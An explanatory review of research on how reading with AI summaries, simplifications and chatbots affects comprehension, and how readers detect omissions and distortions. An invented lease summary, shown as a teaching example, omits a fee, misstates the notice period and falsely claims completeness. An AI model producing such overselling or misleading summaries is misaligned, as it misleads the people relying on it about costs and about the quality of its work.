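# Reading with AI: its effect on understanding, and how people find gaps and dishonesty in AI-written text

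## What understanding a document means and how it is tested

Reading with AI means using a program to rewrite, condense or answer questions about a document, or reading a document that a program wrote. Most of these programs are large language models (LLMs), which learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce new text. For example, tenants put contracts into these programs, and managers read AI-written reports on work that an AI system did. Researchers study whether people understand more when they read this way, and whether they notice what the AI's version leaves out or gets wrong.

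An AI can rewrite a document, summarize it, answer questions about it, or write it. These uses differ in how much content the reader sees from the source text, the original document that the AI's output is about. A rewrite keeps the content and changes the words, so a careful reader can compare the two versions. A summary leaves out most of the content, and the AI chooses what to leave out. When an AI answers questions about a document, readers learn mainly about the points they thought to ask about. When an AI writes the document itself, there may be no source text, only the work or events that the document describes. A finding about plain-language rewrites therefore needs separate evidence before it can be applied to summaries.

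### Wording, textbase and situation model

People use "understanding a text" to mean several abilities. The psychologist Walter Kintsch separated them into levels, which researchers who study reading with AI have adopted.

The lowest level is the exact wording. Graesser and Zwaan write that in most cases people retain it only for the clause they are currently processing. The next level, the textbase, is what a reader retains of the statements a text makes, including how they connect and what topics they fall under. The situation model is the reader's picture of what the text describes. Readers build it partly from the text and partly from what they already knew, so it supports inferences that the text does not state.

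Kintsch and Rawson's *Comprehension* illustrates the difference with two sentences from a lesson on the heart. The sentences explain that blood flows from the atria down to the ventricles through openings in the walls between them, and that these openings are called valves because they open only one way, like trapdoors. A reader with a correct textbase can repeat this and say that the passage was about valves. But a reader who does not also picture two halves of a heart, each with an upper chamber, a lower chamber and a valve between them, cannot correctly infer how the heart works, including what happens when a valve fails to close.

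Skilled readers fill most gaps in a text without noticing. When they read "Fred parked the car. He locked the door", they assume the door is the car's. In an unfamiliar subject, filling gaps takes slow, deliberate effort. Kintsch and Rawson argue that without this effort, new information stays inert, unconnected to the reader's other knowledge. Most people who have to act on a lease or a medical report are unfamiliar with its subject.

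Different questions test different levels of understanding. In *Effects of text availability and reasoning processes on test performance*, Guerrero and Wiley (2018) gave 96 undergraduates two science texts each, of 650 to 1,000 words, with ten multiple-choice questions per text. Five questions were text-based, meaning that a student could find the answer by searching the text for the right words. For a passage on ice ages, one such question was what the greenhouse effect is. The other five questions required inference. One of these was what could cause less solar radiation to reach the earth. The answer was the formation of more mountain ranges, which students had to work out from the statement that snow and ice on mountaintops reflect sunlight back into space.

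Half the students had the texts in front of them during the test. This raised their scores on the text-based questions by almost a full standard deviation (d = .94) but made no detectable difference on the inference questions. Looking things up can therefore replace a textbase, but it did not give these students a situation model. The result may depend on the difficulty of the text. Guerrero and Wiley mention an earlier experiment by Ozuru and colleagues in which undergraduates read a text at ninth-grade level, and access to the text helped them with both kinds of question.

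Reasoning during reading might help with inference even if access to the text does not. In a second experiment, all 48 students wrote an explanation after reading, and half also reread each text, explaining it aloud at five points. The extra explaining raised inference scores only among students whose written explanations were poor. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and the students who explained aloud had also read everything twice.

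AI studies use similar categories under other names. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues tested pupils three days after they had read with a chatbot. They distinguish "literal retention", which requires little or no inference, from "comprehension", which requires pupils to connect parts of the text or bring in outside knowledge. They also tested free recall, in which pupils write down whatever they remember without cues. They note that several earlier studies of AI in education let participants use the AI during the test itself. High scores in those studies may reflect the AI's abilities rather than the participants' understanding.

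### Knowing the answer and understanding why

Philosophers make a related distinction between knowing and understanding. In an example from Duncan Pritchard, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), someone learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. This person can now correctly say why the tides rise and fall, but in Pritchard's view doesn't understand why until they see how the moon's gravity produces that effect.

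Alison Hills explains the difference by what she calls cognitive control. For example, a person may accept, because somebody said so, that giving to charity is right because we owe help to people in great need, yet have only a dim sense of how the second claim supports the first. Someone who understands the connection can put it in their own words, draw new conclusions from it and say what would follow if things were different. The usual illustration is a car mechanic who understands engines and so can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect the others.

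Being told the answer does not guarantee any of this. Hills goes further, arguing that understanding is difficult or impossible to pass on by testimony, because it is an ability and people generally do not acquire abilities by being told things.

Others have objected to both halves of her view. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, argues that the abilities are of the same kind as those in ordinary knowledge. Even to know that a traffic light is red, one must be able to get the colour right when it changes. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities "especially unspecial". On testimony, Stephen Grimm offers an everyday counterexample in which a colleague arrives late and says only "traffic", and the person who was waiting understands.

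The first dispute matters little for testing, since both camps accept that a person who understands can do these things. The second matters more. Grimm's listener understood because they already knew about roads, cars and meetings, and those who think testimony can pass on understanding require the listener to have the right concepts already. This fits Kintsch's account, in which readers build much of their understanding from prior knowledge. An AI's one-line explanation of a lease clause may help a solicitor understand it, while a first-time tenant may only be able to repeat the explanation.

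### How well readers judge their own comprehension

The tenant may not be able to tell. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, argues that neither understanding nor the feeling of understanding requires the other. The psychologist Frank Keil found many cases where people have one without the other. People often think they know how a helicopter achieves lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they are often badly mistaken.

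Psychologists call this kind of self-assessment metacomprehension when it concerns a text. In the usual experiment, people read several texts, predict how well they will do on a test of each one, and then take the tests. The researchers correlate each person's predictions with their scores. A correlation of 1 means the reader ranked the texts perfectly, and 0 means the predictions were unrelated to the scores. *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?* (Prinz, Golke and Wittwer, 2020), a meta-analysis of the existing studies, found an average correlation of +.24.

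If we read that number as a gamma coefficient, one of the two statistics common in these studies, and leave ties aside, a reader who expects to do better on one text than on another is right about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing.

The review *Metacomprehension* also concluded in 2007, after two decades of research, that people's accuracy is "quite poor". But it cautions that the standard method may hold accuracy down, and reports that people achieved high levels with a different method. So +.24 describes readers without help in a typical experiment and shouldn't be taken as a fixed limit.

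Part of the trouble is that readers tend to judge their understanding by how familiar the topic is or how many details they can recall, and recalling details is a sign of a good textbase. Kintsch warned in 1994, in a passage quoted in Matuschak's published notes, that a feeling of understanding at the level of the textbase can hide gaps in the situation model. He was referring to readers who knew a subject well and learned less from a coherent text than from a less coherent one, perhaps because the coherent text didn't make them work out the details. He wrote, "Reading can be too easy". Readers who knew little learned more from the coherent text. Both effects are relevant to AI tools that make documents easier to read, and which effect is stronger presumably depends on the reader.

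People forget these levels at different speeds. Memory researchers can separate the levels by showing people four kinds of sentence after reading: an original sentence, a paraphrase, a statement that is true of the situation but was not in the text, and a false statement. Someone who accepts paraphrases as readily as originals has forgotten the wording, and someone who accepts the true but unstated sentences just as readily has also forgotten the textbase and is relying on the situation model. In *Sentence Memory*, Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990) analysed this kind of recognition after people had read brief texts. According to a research summary by AURA Lab, readers lose the wording first and the textbase more slowly, and the situation model lasts longest. Some memory researchers, however, think a single forgetting curve can account for all the levels.

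If the usual pattern holds, an immediate test and a delayed test (one that people take hours or days after reading, without the text or the AI) can rank the same readers differently. Suppose that one group reads a clear AI summary and another works through the difficult original. Right after reading, the summary group might well answer more factual questions correctly. A week later, both groups would have forgotten much of the textbase, and the comparison would depend on who had built a situation model. The right test depends on why people are reading. An immediate test is more relevant for a patient who reads a leaflet to decide tonight whether to take a drug.

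Readers also tend to judge their comprehension better when they wait a while after reading before writing a summary from memory, apparently because by then they remember fewer details and have to rely on what they understood.

### An invented lease and its summary

A short invented lease shows how the faults of an AI text look from the reader's side.

> The tenancy runs for twelve months from 1 March, at a rent of £900 a month. From 1 September the tenant may give two months' written notice to end it early. A tenant who does so must pay the landlord's costs of finding a new tenant, up to £600. The landlord returns the deposit of £1,000 within fourteen days of the end of the tenancy, less the cost of any damage.

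Here is an AI summary of it, also invented.

> The rent is £900 a month, or £10,200 for the year. From 1 September you can leave early with one month's notice. You get your £1,000 deposit back within fourteen days of the end of the tenancy, less the cost of any damage. This covers everything in the agreement that could cost you money.

A textbase question about the lease would be how much notice the tenant must give. To test the situation model, one could ask how much it will cost a tenant to leave if they take a job in another city and give notice on 1 September. The lease does not state the sum. The tenant owes £1,800 in rent for September and October and up to £600 for finding a replacement, which makes a total of up to £2,400. A tenant who relied on the summary would expect to pay £900.

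The summary leaves out the £600 charge. This is an omission, which means something the reader needed to know is missing from the AI text. Leaving out details the reader didn't need doesn't count, since every summary does that. The summary also gives the notice period as one month instead of two. This is a distortion, a statement in the AI text that the source text contradicts or does not support. The yearly rent is also a distortion, because twelve payments of £900 make £10,800. The closing sentence is overselling, which means describing work as more complete, certain or successful than it is.

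With only the summary, the tenant could certainly catch the wrong rent total, by multiplying. The tenant could not detect the wrong notice period, because one month is an unremarkable figure and conflicts with nothing else in the summary. Nothing in the summary shows that a charge is missing either, though someone who had rented before might think to ask who pays for finding the next tenant. The tenant can see that the closing assurance is sweeping and unsupported, but cannot tell that it is false. The assurance also makes the omission worse, because it gives a tenant who was about to ask about fees a reason not to.

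Checking the summary against the lease makes errors easier to find than omissions. The tenant can find the wrong notice period by comparing each sentence of the summary with the matching part of the lease. To find the missing charge, she has to read the whole lease and check whether the summary leaves out each clause and whether that matters, which is most of the work she wanted the summary to save her.

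One wrong number in the summary is only a mistake. AI text is dishonest when it shows a pattern of misleading readers in the writer's favour. If an AI's errors over many summaries made its work look worse about as often as better, its text would be unreliable but not dishonest, whereas if the errors nearly always made the work look better than it was, the text would be dishonest in this sense, whatever happened inside the model. This definition is broader than ordinary usage, since most people would not call someone a liar without an intention to deceive. But readers see the text and its consequences, not the intention, and the tenant faces the same unexpected bill of up to £1,500 either way. Whether an AI intends to mislead is a separate question that needs different evidence.

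The damage such faults do also depends on the reader. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, as when the tenant has the lease in a drawer but never checks it. Calibration is how well a person's trust in an AI matches how often the AI is right, or how well their confidence in themselves matches how often they are right. If 90 out of 100 statements from a tool are correct, a tenant who gives each one a 90 per cent chance of being correct is well calibrated, but she still doesn't know which ten are wrong. Likewise, a reader can predict their average test score exactly without being able to say which texts they misunderstood.

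## Simplified versions of difficult texts

A rewrite should be safer than a summary, because the reader loses only the difficult words. Google built a system for rewriting difficult texts and tested it on several thousand people. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) calls the method "minimally lossy", meaning that it should lose as little information as possible. *Making complex text understandable* (Ardila and Kakarmath, 2025) distinguishes it from summarizing and from explaining, which often adds information.

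### How Google built the simplifier

What a language model writes depends heavily on its prompt, the instructions it receives. The Google team started from a rough prompt and had several versions of Gemini, the company's language model, improve it in a loop. Each round had five steps:

1. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and fast model, used the current prompt to simplify 123 short texts, which averaged 62 words.
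2. A second model scored how easy each text was to read, from 1 to 10. The team had tuned this scorer against people's ratings of 129 pairs of original and simplified texts.
3. A third model checked fidelity. It split the original into single claims, matched each one to a passage in the rewrite, and listed any claims that appeared only in the rewrite. Faults earned penalty points, such as one for a lost detail, two for a missing claim and four for a false addition.
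4. The system divided the penalty points by ten and subtracted them from the readability score. The average result was the prompt's score.
5. Another model studied the successes and failures and proposed a better prompt.

The team stopped after 824 rounds, when the scores had levelled off. They picked one of the best prompts by hand and added four worked examples.

This formula already trades precision for ease of reading. Because it divides the penalties by ten, one extra point of readability makes up for five missing claims, and a 62-word text may not contain many more than five. The researchers set the weights by judging how serious each fault was. Texts simplified with the final prompt may have lost much less than the formula allowed, but the formula did little to discourage removing a detail that made a text harder to read.

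### What readers gained

The team chose 31 excerpts for the experiment from six subject areas. These were biomedical papers from the PubMed database, biology, law, finance, literature and philosophy, and aerospace and computer science. Each participant read the texts for one subject, and the team excluded people with a background in it. Participants saw the original, the simplified version or both, at random. Some could look at the text while they answered (open-book) and others could not (closed-book). Each text had two multiple-choice questions with five options each, so guessing would score 20 per cent. The paper reports 4,563 participants, but its tables add up to 4,813.

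In the open-book groups, people who read the originals answered 44.3 per cent of the questions correctly, and those who read the simplified versions answered 48.2 per cent correctly, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). In the closed-book groups, who could not see the text while answering, scores fell by up to about nine points for both versions, and the gain stayed at about four. These groups still answered straight after reading, so the study did not measure how much they would remember later.

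Most of the benefit came from the PubMed texts, where simplification raised scores by 14.6 points (interval 8.7 to 20.6), compared with 5.5 in finance, 3.8 in aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 in law. Guidroz and colleagues call these smaller gains significant. But gains of 3.5 or 3.8 points are probably hard to tell from chance, because the groups were about the same size as the PubMed group, whose interval extends six points either way. The overall figure also implies that scores in the two remaining subjects, biology and literature, were on average about two points lower with the simplified texts, a difference that chance could easily produce too.

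On scales from −2 to 2, people with simplified texts rated their confidence 0.24 higher and the ease of the task 0.33 higher than people with the originals. Confidence rose significantly even in biology and in literature and philosophy, where readers apparently didn't get more answers right. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that a rise in confidence is a poor indicator of a rise in comprehension.

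The question with the largest gain, 38 points, asked what happens to the lungs in people with a disease that combines emphysema and fibrosis. The right answer was that lung tissue is destroyed and scarring develops. The original said "diffuse interstitial fibrosis", and the rewrite said "widespread scarring of the lung tissue, called fibrosis". Readers who don't know the word "fibrosis" need that explanation, but once they have it, they can answer by spotting the word "scarring", which requires a textbase but not a situation model.

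The participants were also paid survey-takers with no particular wish to understand the material. The researchers think this lowered scores in every group, and they leave testing motivated readers to future work. They used short excerpts because a pilot study suggested that long texts turned the task into a search for information. The results therefore apply more to difficult paragraphs than to whole documents such as leases.

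### A trial with breast cancer patients

Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers at the University Hospital of Split in Croatia gave 133 women with non-metastatic breast cancer two plain-language summaries of medical evidence, one about exercise during treatment and the other about psychological support. Both were based on reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that collects and assesses medical studies. The researchers randomly assigned 67 patients to read Cochrane's own summaries and 66 to read versions by ChatGPT-4o. The trial's registry entry, University of Split's *Effectiveness of Original vs. AI-Generated Plain Language Summaries of Systematic Reviews*, describes a five-question knowledge test and ratings from 0 to 100 for trust, clarity and other impressions. The main outcome was how strongly the patients intended to follow the advice.

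The researchers found no significant overall difference on any outcome. A small trial can miss a real difference, so this result alone doesn't show that the summaries worked equally well, and the researchers also ran equivalence tests. These tests require a margin, the largest difference the researchers would be willing to ignore. Suppose the margin is ten points on a 100-point scale. One test checks whether the data rule out the AI summaries being ten or more points worse, and another checks whether the data rule out their being ten or more points better. If both possibilities are ruled out, any true difference is probably smaller than ten points. The tests supported equivalence for intention, comprehension, trust and clarity, but not for patients' confidence in their decisions.

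The result depends on the margin, since the same data can show equivalence within ten points but not within three. The registry entry doesn't include a margin, and the researchers added these tests after the planned analysis, so the tests are weaker evidence than one with a margin set in advance. The averages may also hide differences between the two topics, because the effect of the AI version on comprehension, intention and confidence varied by topic.

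A larger trial did set its margin beforehand. In *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026) randomised 465 adults online and planned to accept the AI-assisted summaries if comprehension was less than ten points worse than with the human ones. The scores were 88.9 per cent for the AI-assisted summaries and 89.0 per cent for the human ones, with a confidence interval of about two points either way, so even a three-point margin would have given the same result. However, people had checked the AI summaries and corrected errors in the numbers before the trial, so the result applies to AI drafts that a person has checked.

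Both trials compared one simplification with another. They can support the view that an AI can write a patient summary about as clearly as Cochrane's authors do, but they don't show how much either version helps compared with reading the scientific abstract. Equal scores also wouldn't reveal a fact that both versions left out.

### Ease at the cost of precision

In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) had GPT-4o-mini simplify expert summaries of well-known papers on language processing. Readers from other sciences and engineering then compared the two versions side by side. They found the AI version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons and its sentences simpler in 70.

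Some of the simpler wording lost or changed the original meaning. One summary described a model for analysing sentence structure that adds "latent variables" to its grammar symbols. A latent variable is a quantity that the model has to infer because the data do not record it. The AI version called these "hidden elements", so a newcomer would learn almost nothing from the phrase and have no term to look up. The same rewrite reported an F1 score of 86.6 per cent as "accuracy", which is a different measure from F1, a balance of false finds against misses. In another summary, the AI changed "computational lexicon" to "computer-based dictionary", and it wrote that using some entries to generate sentences directly was "not easy", where the original said they were "not suitable" for this.

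Google's rewrites contain similar changes. One passage said that estoppel, a rule that stops people from going back on certain claims, may affect "substantive rights". In the rewrite, "substantive" became "important". Lawyers use "substantive" to distinguish rules about what people owe each other from rules of court procedure, and the original passage used that distinction to explain which country's law applies.

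The readers in Im and Färber's study would have had difficulty noticing such losses, because the study deliberately recruited people from outside the field. They also stated a preference but were not tested on their understanding. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) measured both ratings and comprehension in 50 lay readers of health summaries and found essentially no correlation between the two. *ReLay* also cites an earlier study by Guo and colleagues in which readers rated AI and human summaries similarly but understood the AI ones less well.

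A rewrite can often avoid the loss by keeping the technical term and explaining it. GPT-4o-mini did this in several places in the summary with the hidden elements, such as when it described a problem as "very complex and difficult (NP-hard)". Google's system did the same with "fibrosis". Im and Färber had computer scientists edit 47 of the AI versions, and the editors restored many technical terms while keeping some of the clearer AI phrasing. The edited versions scored about one school grade harder on a standard readability formula. Nobody tested them on the intended readers, so we don't know whether those readers would have understood more. The researchers also ran no significance tests, and they have a mild interest in showing that expert editing is valuable, because their published corpus includes it.

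Explanations bring a different risk, because the AI has to supply information that the source text does not contain. One of Google's texts was a page from the US tax authority which says that most nonresident aliens cannot take the standard deduction. The rewrite introduces a distortion by explaining "nonresident alien" as "someone not a US citizen living in the US". That description also fits a foreigner with permanent residence in the United States, who counts as a resident for tax purposes and can normally take the deduction.

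Chan and colleagues found signs of the same problem with a newer model, GPT-5.2. When it wrote a general summary, the scientific abstract supported 97.6 per cent of its simplified claims, and short extracts from medical papers confirmed 64 per cent of the explanations it had added. When it tailored summaries to a reader profile, the figures fell to 95.2 and 51 per cent. An unconfirmed explanation may still be true, since the check used only five extracts. *FactPICO* (2024) had found a similar trade-off in three older models, whose simpler medical summaries had more false additions. Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026) reported that a Spanish evaluation of AI-simplified medical reports still found oversimplification and invented content.

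### What the comprehension questions missed

Google's team wrote its questions from the original texts, without seeing the rewrites. This was a good precaution, because people who read a rewrite would have lost marks on questions about anything it left out. But two questions cannot cover everything in a paragraph, and question writers tend to ask about the main points, which a rewrite is most likely to keep. A tenant who had read only the faulty summary of the invented lease would get full marks on a test about the monthly rent and the deposit.

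The lung text, where simplification helped most, contains a change of this kind. The original calls the disease "increasingly recognized", meaning that doctors identify it more often, but the rewrite says it is "becoming more common". Neither question tested this difference. Another text was about CAR T-cell therapy, which uses a patient's own immune cells against cancer. The original gives a 9 per cent response rate for solid tumours, but the rewrite gives "only a 9% success rate overall". Someone with leukaemia, which is not a solid tumour, could take that figure as their own chance of success and still answer both questions correctly.

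These examples don't show how often such changes occur. Guidroz and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the rewriting could have misled readers, and they could not tell whether the lower scores on some questions came from distortion or chance. Google, where the authors worked, had a commercial interest in the result, since it launched the system as Simplify, a feature of its iPhone app, on the day it announced the study. Google's publication page lists the work as *LLM-based Lossless Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension*, although the abstract below it has "minimally lossy".

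Someone who knows the subject has to compare a rewrite with the original to measure how much it loses. Radiologists did this in a German study of 200 cancer patients, described in AuntMinnie's *LLMs improve patient comprehension of oncologic CT reports*. Half the patients received scan reports simplified by Meta's Llama 3.3 model, and found these reports much easier to understand and more useful. According to The ASCO Post, the radiologists found factual errors in 6 per cent of the simplified reports, omissions in 7 per cent and inappropriate additions in 3 per cent.

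## Reading with a chatbot beside the text

A reader who uses a chatbot beside a document can still see the source text and decides what to ask about. This avoids losing information in a rewrite, but the chatbot may do work that the reader needs to do to understand the text. In 2024, Kreijkes and colleagues compared using a chatbot with taking notes in seven English secondary schools.

### Chatbot against notes

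The experiment involved 405 pupils aged 14 and 15. The researchers analysed the results of 344 and excluded the rest, mainly for missing the second session. Each pupil studied two history passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid in South Africa and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. The researchers asked them to understand and learn the passages but did not mention the test they would take three days later.

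Every pupil studied one passage with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the other passage, 184 pupils (Group 1) took notes without the chatbot, and 160 (Group 2) took notes and used the chatbot. The study randomly assigned pupils to groups and randomized the order of the passages and methods.

The main comparisons are therefore between the chatbot and the other method the same pupil used. Each pupil brings the same reading ability to both methods, so differences in ability largely cancel out. Comparing notes alone with notes plus chatbot is harder because different pupils used them, and the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory.

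| Average score | Group 1: chatbot | Group 1: notes | Group 2: chatbot | Group 2: chatbot and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal retention (out of 20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | 8.95 | 9.68 |
| Comprehension (out of 12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | 3.80 | 4.11 |
| Free recall (out of 50) | 4.32 | 5.36 | 4.32 | 4.20 |

Taking notes led to higher scores than using the chatbot on all three measures. After adjusting for school, passage and other differences, the estimated advantage was 1.92 points for literal retention (95 per cent confidence interval 1.42 to 2.42) and 0.95 for comprehension (0.62 to 1.28), so notes helped with the situation model as well as the textbase. Taking notes as well as using the chatbot brought smaller gains over the chatbot alone, of 0.57 and 0.35 points, both only just significant, and no gain in free recall.

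Copying may explain why the combination helped less. For a quarter of the pupils who had both tools, more than 70 per cent of the three-word sequences in their notes also appeared in the chatbot's replies. The researchers suggest having pupils question the chatbot before taking notes, or having the software block pasting, but they have not tested either idea.

### What pupils preferred and what they asked

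Pupils in Group 1 nonetheless preferred the chatbot to notes, by 42 per cent to 27 per cent. They also rated it as more enjoyable, less difficult and more helpful for understanding and learning the text. They gave these ratings straight after studying, and the chatbot may have made the passage easier to follow at the time, but they were wrong about which method would help them more three days later. In Group 2, half preferred the combination and 16 per cent preferred the chatbot alone. Pupils who preferred the chatbot alone most often said this was because it did the work for them.

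The pupils sent the chatbot 4,929 messages, which the researchers sorted with the help of GPT-4. Pupils most often asked for background or deeper explanation (2,265 messages), such as how apartheid affects people today. They also asked the chatbot to condense the passage (749), for example into five key points or a timeline, and to help with the text itself (615), such as the meaning of "sanction". About a tenth of the messages were off-topic. Only six messages questioned whether the chatbot could be trusted.

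We need to know what a reader does before and after asking a question to tell whether it makes them think or only requests an answer. Kreijkes and colleagues draw on a scheme by the psychologist Michelene Chi, in which learners are passive when they only take information in, active when they select or repeat parts of it, and constructive when they produce something new, such as an explanation or a link to what they already know. A conversation counts as interactive only if both sides contribute something substantial.

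One pupil asked why America was afraid of communism. A reader who guesses at the reason before asking, then compares the guess with the reply, is doing constructive work, but another could type the same question and skim the reply. The researchers could not tell from the messages which had happened. Asking for five key points leaves the reader less to do, because deciding which points matter is part of understanding a text. One pupil asked the chatbot to set four questions and mark the answers, but only 39 messages asked for this kind of study help.

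The test covered only what was in the passages, but the pupils may also have learned other things from the chatbot. One pupil, for example, asked for Nelson Mandela's life story.

### The missing group

No group of pupils only read a passage, without notes or a chatbot. The researchers had hoped to recruit 600 pupils and did not have enough for another group. They also assumed that almost any activity beyond passive reading would improve learning, so plain reading would be easy to beat.

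If that assumption holds for chatbots, the pupils learned more with the chatbot than they would have by reading alone. But a chatbot might distract readers or take up time they would have spent rereading. The results don't show whether using the chatbot was better than reading alone, no different, or worse. Kreijkes and colleagues acknowledge that a group that only read the text would have been useful.

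The comparison with notes may also have put the chatbot at a disadvantage. About half the pupils often or always took notes when studying, while about 15 per cent used a chatbot that often. The model is also now old. Because the passages suited the pupils' level, a few of them did not know what to ask. A chatbot could be more useful with a text that readers cannot understand on their own.

### More effort without a clear gain

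If notes helped the pupils because they took effort, AI tools that leave more of the work to the reader should also improve understanding. Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, tested this with comments attached to passages in a document. They ran three experiments, with 26, 30 and 32 adults in the final analyses. Participants read texts of about 500 words and had to create three notes, or get three replies from the AI, for each text. Two hours later they had 60 seconds to answer six multiple-choice questions per text, without seeing it.

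In the first experiment, readers put questions to the AI either in a separate chat panel or in the margin. In the second, the AI summarised passages that either the reader or the AI had selected. The third compared six ways of making a note about a passage:

- getting an AI summary of it
- filling in blanks in an AI summary
- asking the AI a question
- answering a practice question from the AI
- writing a note and getting the AI's feedback
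- writing a note without AI

None of the three experiments found a significant difference in comprehension. In the third, the median score was 4 out of 6 with AI summaries and 5 with each of the other methods, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .054). Readers rated the mental demand of writing their own notes at 61 out of 100, compared with 11.5 for AI summaries. Overall, they ranked filling in the blanks first and writing without AI last.

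Joshi and Vogel conclude that methods such as AI summaries may harm comprehension less than one might assume. But their experiments could easily have missed a real effect. The pupils' advantage from notes was about 0.4 standard deviations. If 32 people each try two methods, an experiment has only about a 60% chance of finding a significant difference for an effect of that size, and the chance is lower when researchers compare six methods using a short quiz. They also ran two follow-up experiments, one with a 24-hour gap before the test and another with graduate-level texts from Google's simplification study. Neither found a significant difference, which makes it less likely that the short delay or the easy texts explain the original result.

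The adults also had more reason to concentrate, because they could earn a bonus for a test score in the top quarter, whereas the pupils did not know they would be tested. Most of the methods also required readers to choose the passages for their notes, even when the AI wrote the notes. Choosing passages may have made them read more carefully, as some participants said. The experiments do not fill the gap left by the school study, since people in the condition without AI also had to write notes.

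### Interpretations that nobody asked for

An experiment on poetry did include people who worked with the text alone. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 400 adults to interpret three poems with no help, with one AI interpretation on the screen, or with three. Participants first read each poem by themselves, then picked out three features, such as a striking phrase, and explained in two or three sentences what each contributed. GPT-4o had written the interpretations by doing the same task, so readers with AI help saw a finished answer without asking for it.

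Two graders with English degrees scored the explanations from 1 to 5. The average was 1.65 for people working alone, 2.52 for those with one AI interpretation and 2.25 for those with three. GPT-4o's own answers averaged 4.00. Seeing one interpretation also made people enjoy the poems more and feel more confident, but only if they had never taken a college humanities course. Seeing three had no such benefit and made the more experienced readers less confident.

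People could see the interpretations while they wrote, and they were not tested later without them. When one interpretation was available, 15 per cent of answers were identical to it. The average score of these answers, 3.56, reflects GPT-4o's ability rather than the readers'.

Copying does not explain the whole gain. Answers that shared fewer words with the AI's interpretation averaged 2.30, well above the 1.65 for people working alone. Zhi and colleagues suggest that one good example may give readers a standard to aim for, even if they don't use it. This is plausible, but these answers could still share more than half their words with the AI's. The people who wrote them had also chosen to rely on it less, and may have been better at interpreting poems to begin with.

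The findings on enjoyment have the same difficulty. When people's answers matched the AI's exactly, they rated their enjoyment of the poem at 4.96 out of 7, compared with 6.12 when the overlap was low. Copying may have made the poems less enjoyable, or people may have been more likely to copy when they disliked a poem.

### Asking for explanations or for finished work

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) compared people working with and without AI, then tested both groups without it. The 52 participants were programmers, who had to learn new concepts from written instructions and examples, much as the reader of a technical document does. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, an add-on for the Python programming language that lets a program do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly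 chosen half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write all the code on request.

The participants then took a quiz without AI, in which they answered questions about concepts, explained code and looked for faults in it. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group had not been significantly faster at the programming. The gap was largest on the questions about finding faults, perhaps because people without AI had run into more errors while programming (a median of three, against one) and had to fix them themselves.

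Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people into six patterns of use.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
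| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |

People who asked for explanations scored higher than those who delegated. The five who had the AI write code and also explain it averaged about 75 per cent, against 39 per cent for the four who only had it write code. Including the seven who asked only about concepts, all twelve averaged about 69 per cent. The group without AI averaged 67 per cent, so even the people who used the assistant well learned only about as much as those who didn't have it.

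With so few people in each pattern, one or two unusual participants could change an average considerably. Of the 25 AI users with recordings, 21 asked for an explanation at least once, including at least eight of the twelve people in the three low-scoring patterns. So an occasional request was not enough for a high score. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference either.

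Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one small program themselves and produce another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both programs to see how many the participants would find. On average, participants found 11 per cent more of the errors in the code they had written themselves, and found them 20 per cent faster. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task had significantly worse understanding.

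### Good questions or good readers

Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned which programmers had the AI, but those programmers chose how to use it. Someone who already knew a lot about this kind of programming could ask better questions and also do better on the quiz, even if the questions taught them nothing. Anthropic accepts that comparing these patterns of use does not show cause and effect.

The number of questions people ask an AI seems to matter little. Among Shen and Tamkin's AI users, those who sent more messages did not score higher. Chan and colleagues let 50 readers of health summaries question an AI, and neither the number nor the length of their messages predicted how much their comprehension improved. Both groups were small, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected.

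An experiment on arithmetic gives a better idea of how much depends on the person. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some adults a GPT-5 assistant while they practised fraction problems. They then removed it and gave everyone three more problems. Among the 585 people they analysed, the AI group solved 71 per cent of these and the control group solved 77 per cent. Within the AI group, people who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, and those who did not use the AI solved 89 per cent.

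These groups had done about equally well on a pretest, which counts against the idea that weaker people were more likely to ask for answers. But the pretest had only three easy problems. The people who ignored the AI also beat the control group by 12 points, although neither group had used AI. That gap is probably too large to be chance, so those who ignored the AI must have differed from the average participant in some way the pretest missed, such as determination.

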